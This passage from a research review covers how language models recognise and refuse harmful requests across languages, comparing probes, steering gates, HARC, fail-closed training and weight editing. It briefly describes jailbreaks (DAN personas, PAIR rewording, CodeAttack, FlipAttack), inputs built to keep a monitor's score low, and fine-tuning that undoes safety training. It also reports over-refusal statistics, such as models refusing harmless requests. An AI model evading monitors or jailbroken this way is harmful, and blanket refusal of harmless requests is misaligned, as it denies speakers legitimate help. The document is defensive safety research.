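| Harmless requests flagged | 1% | 0.04% | 9% |
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 75% | Over 99% |

If a tenth of all requests came in the higher-scoring language and the rest in English, that tenth would account for about half of the false alarms. Khatri and colleagues warn that activation monitors could flag some linguistic styles disproportionately, though they did not measure this. Aziz and colleagues found lower scores for harmful requests in low-resource languages, which would mainly cause a monitor to miss harm. But a monitor that learned to treat unfamiliar text as suspicious would wrongly flag harmless requests from people who write in less common languages.

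Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, but it requires many harmless examples in every language. With only 200 per language, a 1% false-alarm rate means two flagged requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. Mixed-language and encoded requests are harder because the service would first have to determine which threshold applies. No threshold can help if the model did not understand the request and its activations contain no sign of harm.

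Attackers can also target a probe directly by writing inputs designed to keep its score low.

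## Can recognition be made to trigger refusal?

A monitor only flags harmful requests. Researchers have also tried to make the model itself refuse them, either by changing its activations while it runs or by changing its weights.

### Steering after a classifier detects harm

Adding the harmfulness direction to every request makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore steer each request according to a small classifier, which they call a latent gate. They compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and project a request's activation onto the 10-dimensional subspace that these directions span. This reduces several thousand numbers to ten, written z, which logistic regression combines into one score:

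g = w · z + c

The gate labels the request harmful if g exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language. If the request is labeled harmful, the method adds λ times the pooled high-resource harmfulness direction to the activation. Otherwise, it ablates that direction. The multiplier λ is the upper quartile of harmful scores minus the lower quartile of harmless scores in the high-resource languages. If those quartiles were 10 and 1, λ would be 9, and a harmful Khmer request that scored 4 would rise to 13, above most harmful requests in high-resource languages.

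Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with two earlier steering methods, which they adapted to the same examples. CAST steers a request if its activation is similar enough to a "condition" vector. AdaSteer combines a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction and calculates how much of each to use for each request. They measured selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused, so a model that refused everything or nothing would score zero. The table gives averages over six low-resource languages.

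| Method | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Latent gate, no examples in the target language | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Latent gate, 32 examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, 32 examples per class | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, 32 examples per class | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

With 32 examples per class, the gate raised refusal of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose by about three points, to 12.7%. On average, CAST and AdaSteer did no better than no steering, so the unsteered models are the stronger baseline. AdaSteer's very low score is partly due to the adaptation. With the vectors its developers released, its selectivity averaged 29.4.

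A gate can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. When the classifier labels a harmful request harmless, the method removes the harmfulness direction, which can prevent a refusal the model would otherwise have made. Without target-language examples, Llama's refusal rate on harmful Khmer requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3%.

An average can also hide heavy over-refusal. In Yoruba, the calibrated gate made Qwen refuse 87.2% of harmful requests but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8% without steering. These harmless requests were easy to distinguish from harmful ones, so over-refusal could be even higher for harmless questions that contain alarming words.

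### Requests that the model still answers

With the gate, the remaining failures fall into two groups. In the first, the classifier labels a harmful request harmless. In the second, it labels the request harmful and the method adds the direction, but the model still doesn't refuse.

| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Flagged requests then refused | Remaining failures: classifier error | Remaining failures: flagged and steered |
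|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.5% | 70% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma | 90.6% | 99% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 67.9% | 61% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Gemma fits the threshold account well. Once the classifier had flagged a request and the method had raised the request's score, Gemma almost always refused. Nearly all of its remaining failures were classifier errors, and Aziz and colleagues expect better calibration to fix most of them. Their finding that unrefused harmful requests lay closer to the classifier's boundary than those the method had corrected supports this view, but calibration can't help where harmful and harmless requests overlap.

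Qwen still answered 30% of the flagged requests after steering gave them scores typical of harmful requests in high-resource languages, or higher. A low score at that layer can't explain these answers unless Qwen refuses only at a higher score in low-resource languages than in English. A weak link between the harm signal and refusal could explain them instead, as could Qwen's poor command of the language.

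The clearest case is Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests still went unrefused after steering. Some of these failures may be unusable replies, since Oppong and colleagues reported corrupted text in Qwen's Amharic output. In Burmese, by contrast, classifier errors accounted for 89% of Qwen's remaining failures, so the same repair won't suit every language even within one model.

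### Training harmfulness and refusal together

If the link between recognizing harm and refusing is weak, training may be able to strengthen it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) first examined how different jailbreaks affect recognition and refusal. They took harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two prompt positions as Zhao and colleagues. They also computed a second pair of directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, comparing harmful replies with benign ones to get the harmfulness direction and refusals with harmful replies to get the refusal direction.

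Three jailbreaks were tested on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN tells the model to play a persona, PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task.

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Both signals, in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
| PAIR | Suppressed | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

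Chua and colleagues infer that a model may miss the harm in a request but recognize it while writing the answer. Their measurement is somewhat biased toward this reading, because they plotted each group of replies at the token where its signal peaked. A high harmfulness score could also reflect the subject of the reply, since the harmfulness direction came from comparing harmful and benign text. Chua and colleagues also conclude that successful attacks suppress refusal before the model writes anything. PAIR doesn't fit this conclusion, because the refusal signal was active on its successful prompts, yet the model answered them.

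The training method, also called HARC, uses both positions. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine similarity for refusal. For a harmful request the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the similarity that training aims for. If m were 0.5 and a request had values of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and training would raise only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss penalizes any positive value of either. The same kind of loss applies to the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals of harmful requests and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

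Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling the two directions. The loss trains both to be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, but no term in it makes one depend on the other. A model could therefore satisfy the loss by learning a second way to trigger refusal that doesn't use the original harm signal.

HARC was compared with six baselines, including the unmodified model. The table shows the average success rate of four jailbreaks and how often the model refused safe XSTest questions.

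| Version | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: safe questions refused | Qwen: attacks that succeeded | Qwen: safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Supervised refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
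| CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Some baselines blocked more attacks than HARC, but they refused many more safe questions. RepBend, which changes how a model represents harmful inputs, made Qwen refuse every safe question. HARC's advantage is therefore mainly its low rate of over-refusal, but it is unclear how much of this comes from coupling. The supervised version used the same data but lacked the term that keeps replies to harmless requests close to the original model's, and that term could also reduce over-refusal. Training at only the prompt or only the reply blocked attacks about as well as training at both but led to more over-refusal.

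The main tests contain no translated requests. CodeAttack is the closest to an encoded request, and HARC helped least against it. The attack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Chua and colleagues attribute the weak result to activations that are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which they say gives the loss little to amplify. But a cosine changes fastest at 90 degrees, so this loss should have a strong effect on such activations if they occur in training. The result may instead be weak because the training set contained too few such requests. Chua and colleagues suggest including these attacks among the examples used to compute the directions. An encoding that the model can't decode would be harder to handle,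 because training would have nothing to separate.

### Several routes to refusal

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to make refusal harder to disable. They call current models "fail-open" because disabling one refusal direction is enough to make a model answer harmful requests, even though refusal has several components. All six jailbreaks they examined weakened the same direction, by as much as 83%. A "fail-closed" model would still refuse if one route to refusal were disabled.

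Their training runs for ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient-based search of Wollschläger and colleagues. It then removes that direction and all earlier ones from the activations:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. The model learns to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts again with those directions removed at every layer and token, so it must refuse by other means. A second loss term keeps its replies to 4,700 harmless prompts close to the original model's.

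On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong removed only the latest direction in each round of training, the model gave harmful answers 97% of the time on the same test. Training with all earlier directions removed was therefore essential. But since the model kept refusing without any of the ten, its refusals must also depend on something else. Five of the ten directions were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms.

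After training, the six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 28.4% before training and 2.1% to 11.1% with four other defences. The difference from the best of the other defences was not statistically significant.

One of the six attacks, FlipAttack, is a simple encoding that changes the order of a request's words by a reversible rule. None of the six is a translation. The defence reduced FlipAttack's success rate from 61% to 3% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 82% to 21.5% on Gemma 2 9B. Another defence reduced it to zero on the same Gemma model, so the encoding does not make the remaining successes unavoidable.

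Extra routes from recognition to refusal would help most where a jailbreak disables one route but leaves the harm signal intact. Translation might instead weaken the signal that all the routes use, and then they could fail together. Testing the trained models on requests in Swahili or Yoruba would show whether they do.

### Training languages to agree

Other researchers work on the differences between languages directly. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, add a consistency loss to ordinary safety training. For each training prompt, they take the activation at the last prompt token in every language, apply a learned linear map and scale the results to length 1. They then arrange the vectors as columns of a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors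 point the same way, only the first singular value, σ₁, is above zero. For two languages whose vectors have cosine c,

σ₁ = √(1 + c) and σ₂ = √(1 − c)

so perpendicular vectors give 1 and 1, and identical ones give 1.41 and 0. The loss rewards a σ₁ that is large relative to the rest:

L = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

Here τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss favours σ₁. The method requires translated prompts but no model answers in the other languages, so it takes fewer resources than conventional multilingual training. Bu and colleagues tested it in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. They report that it made safety in all ten comparable with English, with limited effect on general ability.

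The loss alone doesn't guarantee a shared representation of harm. The learned map includes a constant, and a large enough constant would make all the vectors nearly parallel regardless of what the model represented. So the evidence that the method works has to come from the model's replies.

Bu and colleagues also measure agreement, the share of language pairs in which a model's replies to the same request are both safe or both unsafe. If a model replies safely in eight of ten languages and unsafely in the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%. A model that replied unsafely in every language would score 100%, so agreement is useful only alongside the safety rate.

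Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, avoid training by calculating a change to a small part of the network. They identify neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests. For harmful requests in low-resource languages, they then measure the gap D between the activations of these neurons and their activations for the English versions. The change to the weights, ΔW, minimizes

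‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where X_low contains the layer's inputs for harmful requests in low-resource languages and X_safe its inputs for harmless requests. The first term moves the neurons towards their English pattern, the second limits the effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. An added limit on the rank of ΔW makes it simpler still, and a formula gives the best solution in one calculation. If harmful and harmless inputs look alike to the layer, however, the first two terms conflict, and no ΔW can satisfy both.

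The researchers compared the edit with *MPO* (2025), a training method that uses English as a reference for how strongly a model should prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. The table shows the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests.

| Model and language | Unmodified | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
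| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit prevented about 39% of the unsafe answers in Bengali, while MPO prevented 74%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the edit did better than MPO in Bengali but slightly increased unsafe answers in Hebrew. It also increased unsafe answers in Hebrew on Llama-3.2-1B, from 109 to 115. Liang and colleagues found that the sets of safety-related neurons overlapped less for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. An English pattern may therefore be a poor target for some languages.

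### Matching the repair to the failure

These methods make different assumptions about what the model already represents, and they differ in cost.

| Method | What the model must already represent | Harmless requests refused | General ability | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent gate | Harm, in a subspace shared with high-resource languages | Everyday tasks: from about 10% to 13% | Almost unchanged, on a weak test | Activations at run time and labelled examples in each language |
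| HARC | Harm, in the request or the reply | XSTest: from 11% to 4% on Llama | Average almost unchanged | Fine-tuning |
| Fail-closed training | Harm, in a form that new routes can use | XSTest: from 8% to 20%, average of five models | Average accuracy from 63.4% to 62.9% | Ten rounds of fine-tuning |
| Consistency training | Enough meaning to match translations | Not among the listed measures | Limited effect reported | Fine-tuning and translated prompts |
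| Weight editing | A difference between harmful and harmless inputs in each language | Not in the main results | Losses of up to 2.5 points on two tests | Access to weights and translated examples |

The over-refusal figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest questions in training and tested on 50 others, yet over-refusal still rose. Aziz and colleagues measured the latent gate's effect on general ability with a multiple-choice test in four low-resource languages. The unsteered models scored between 23% and 35%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Because these scores were already little better than guessing, they had little room to fall, and the test could easily miss damage.

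The latent gate added only 0.7% to 2.2% to the time needed to write a reply, but using it requires access to a model's activations as it runs, with the ability to change them. The other methods change the weights once, and each reply then takes about as much computation as before. A company can apply any of these methods to its own closed model, but customers who can only send requests to the model can't. Anyone who can change the weights can also undo the repair. In Chua and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC.

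Aziz and colleagues recommend testing whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a fix. Their results suggest that Gemma needs a better classifier. For Qwen in Swahili or Sinhala, where most remaining failures occurred after steering, training the link between recognition and refusal seems more promising. Consistency training could help where a model understands a request but represents it differently from the English version. Both consistency training and the classifier that Yang and colleagues attached to a middle layer depend on the model having some understanding of the language.

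None of these repairs can give a model understanding it lacks. If a model can't understand a request in Amharic, it needs more Amharic text in training, and perhaps a tokenizer that breaks Amharic words into fewer pieces. Forcing the model to refuse whatever it can't understand would reduce harmful answers, but it would also deny Amharic speakers answers to harmless questions.
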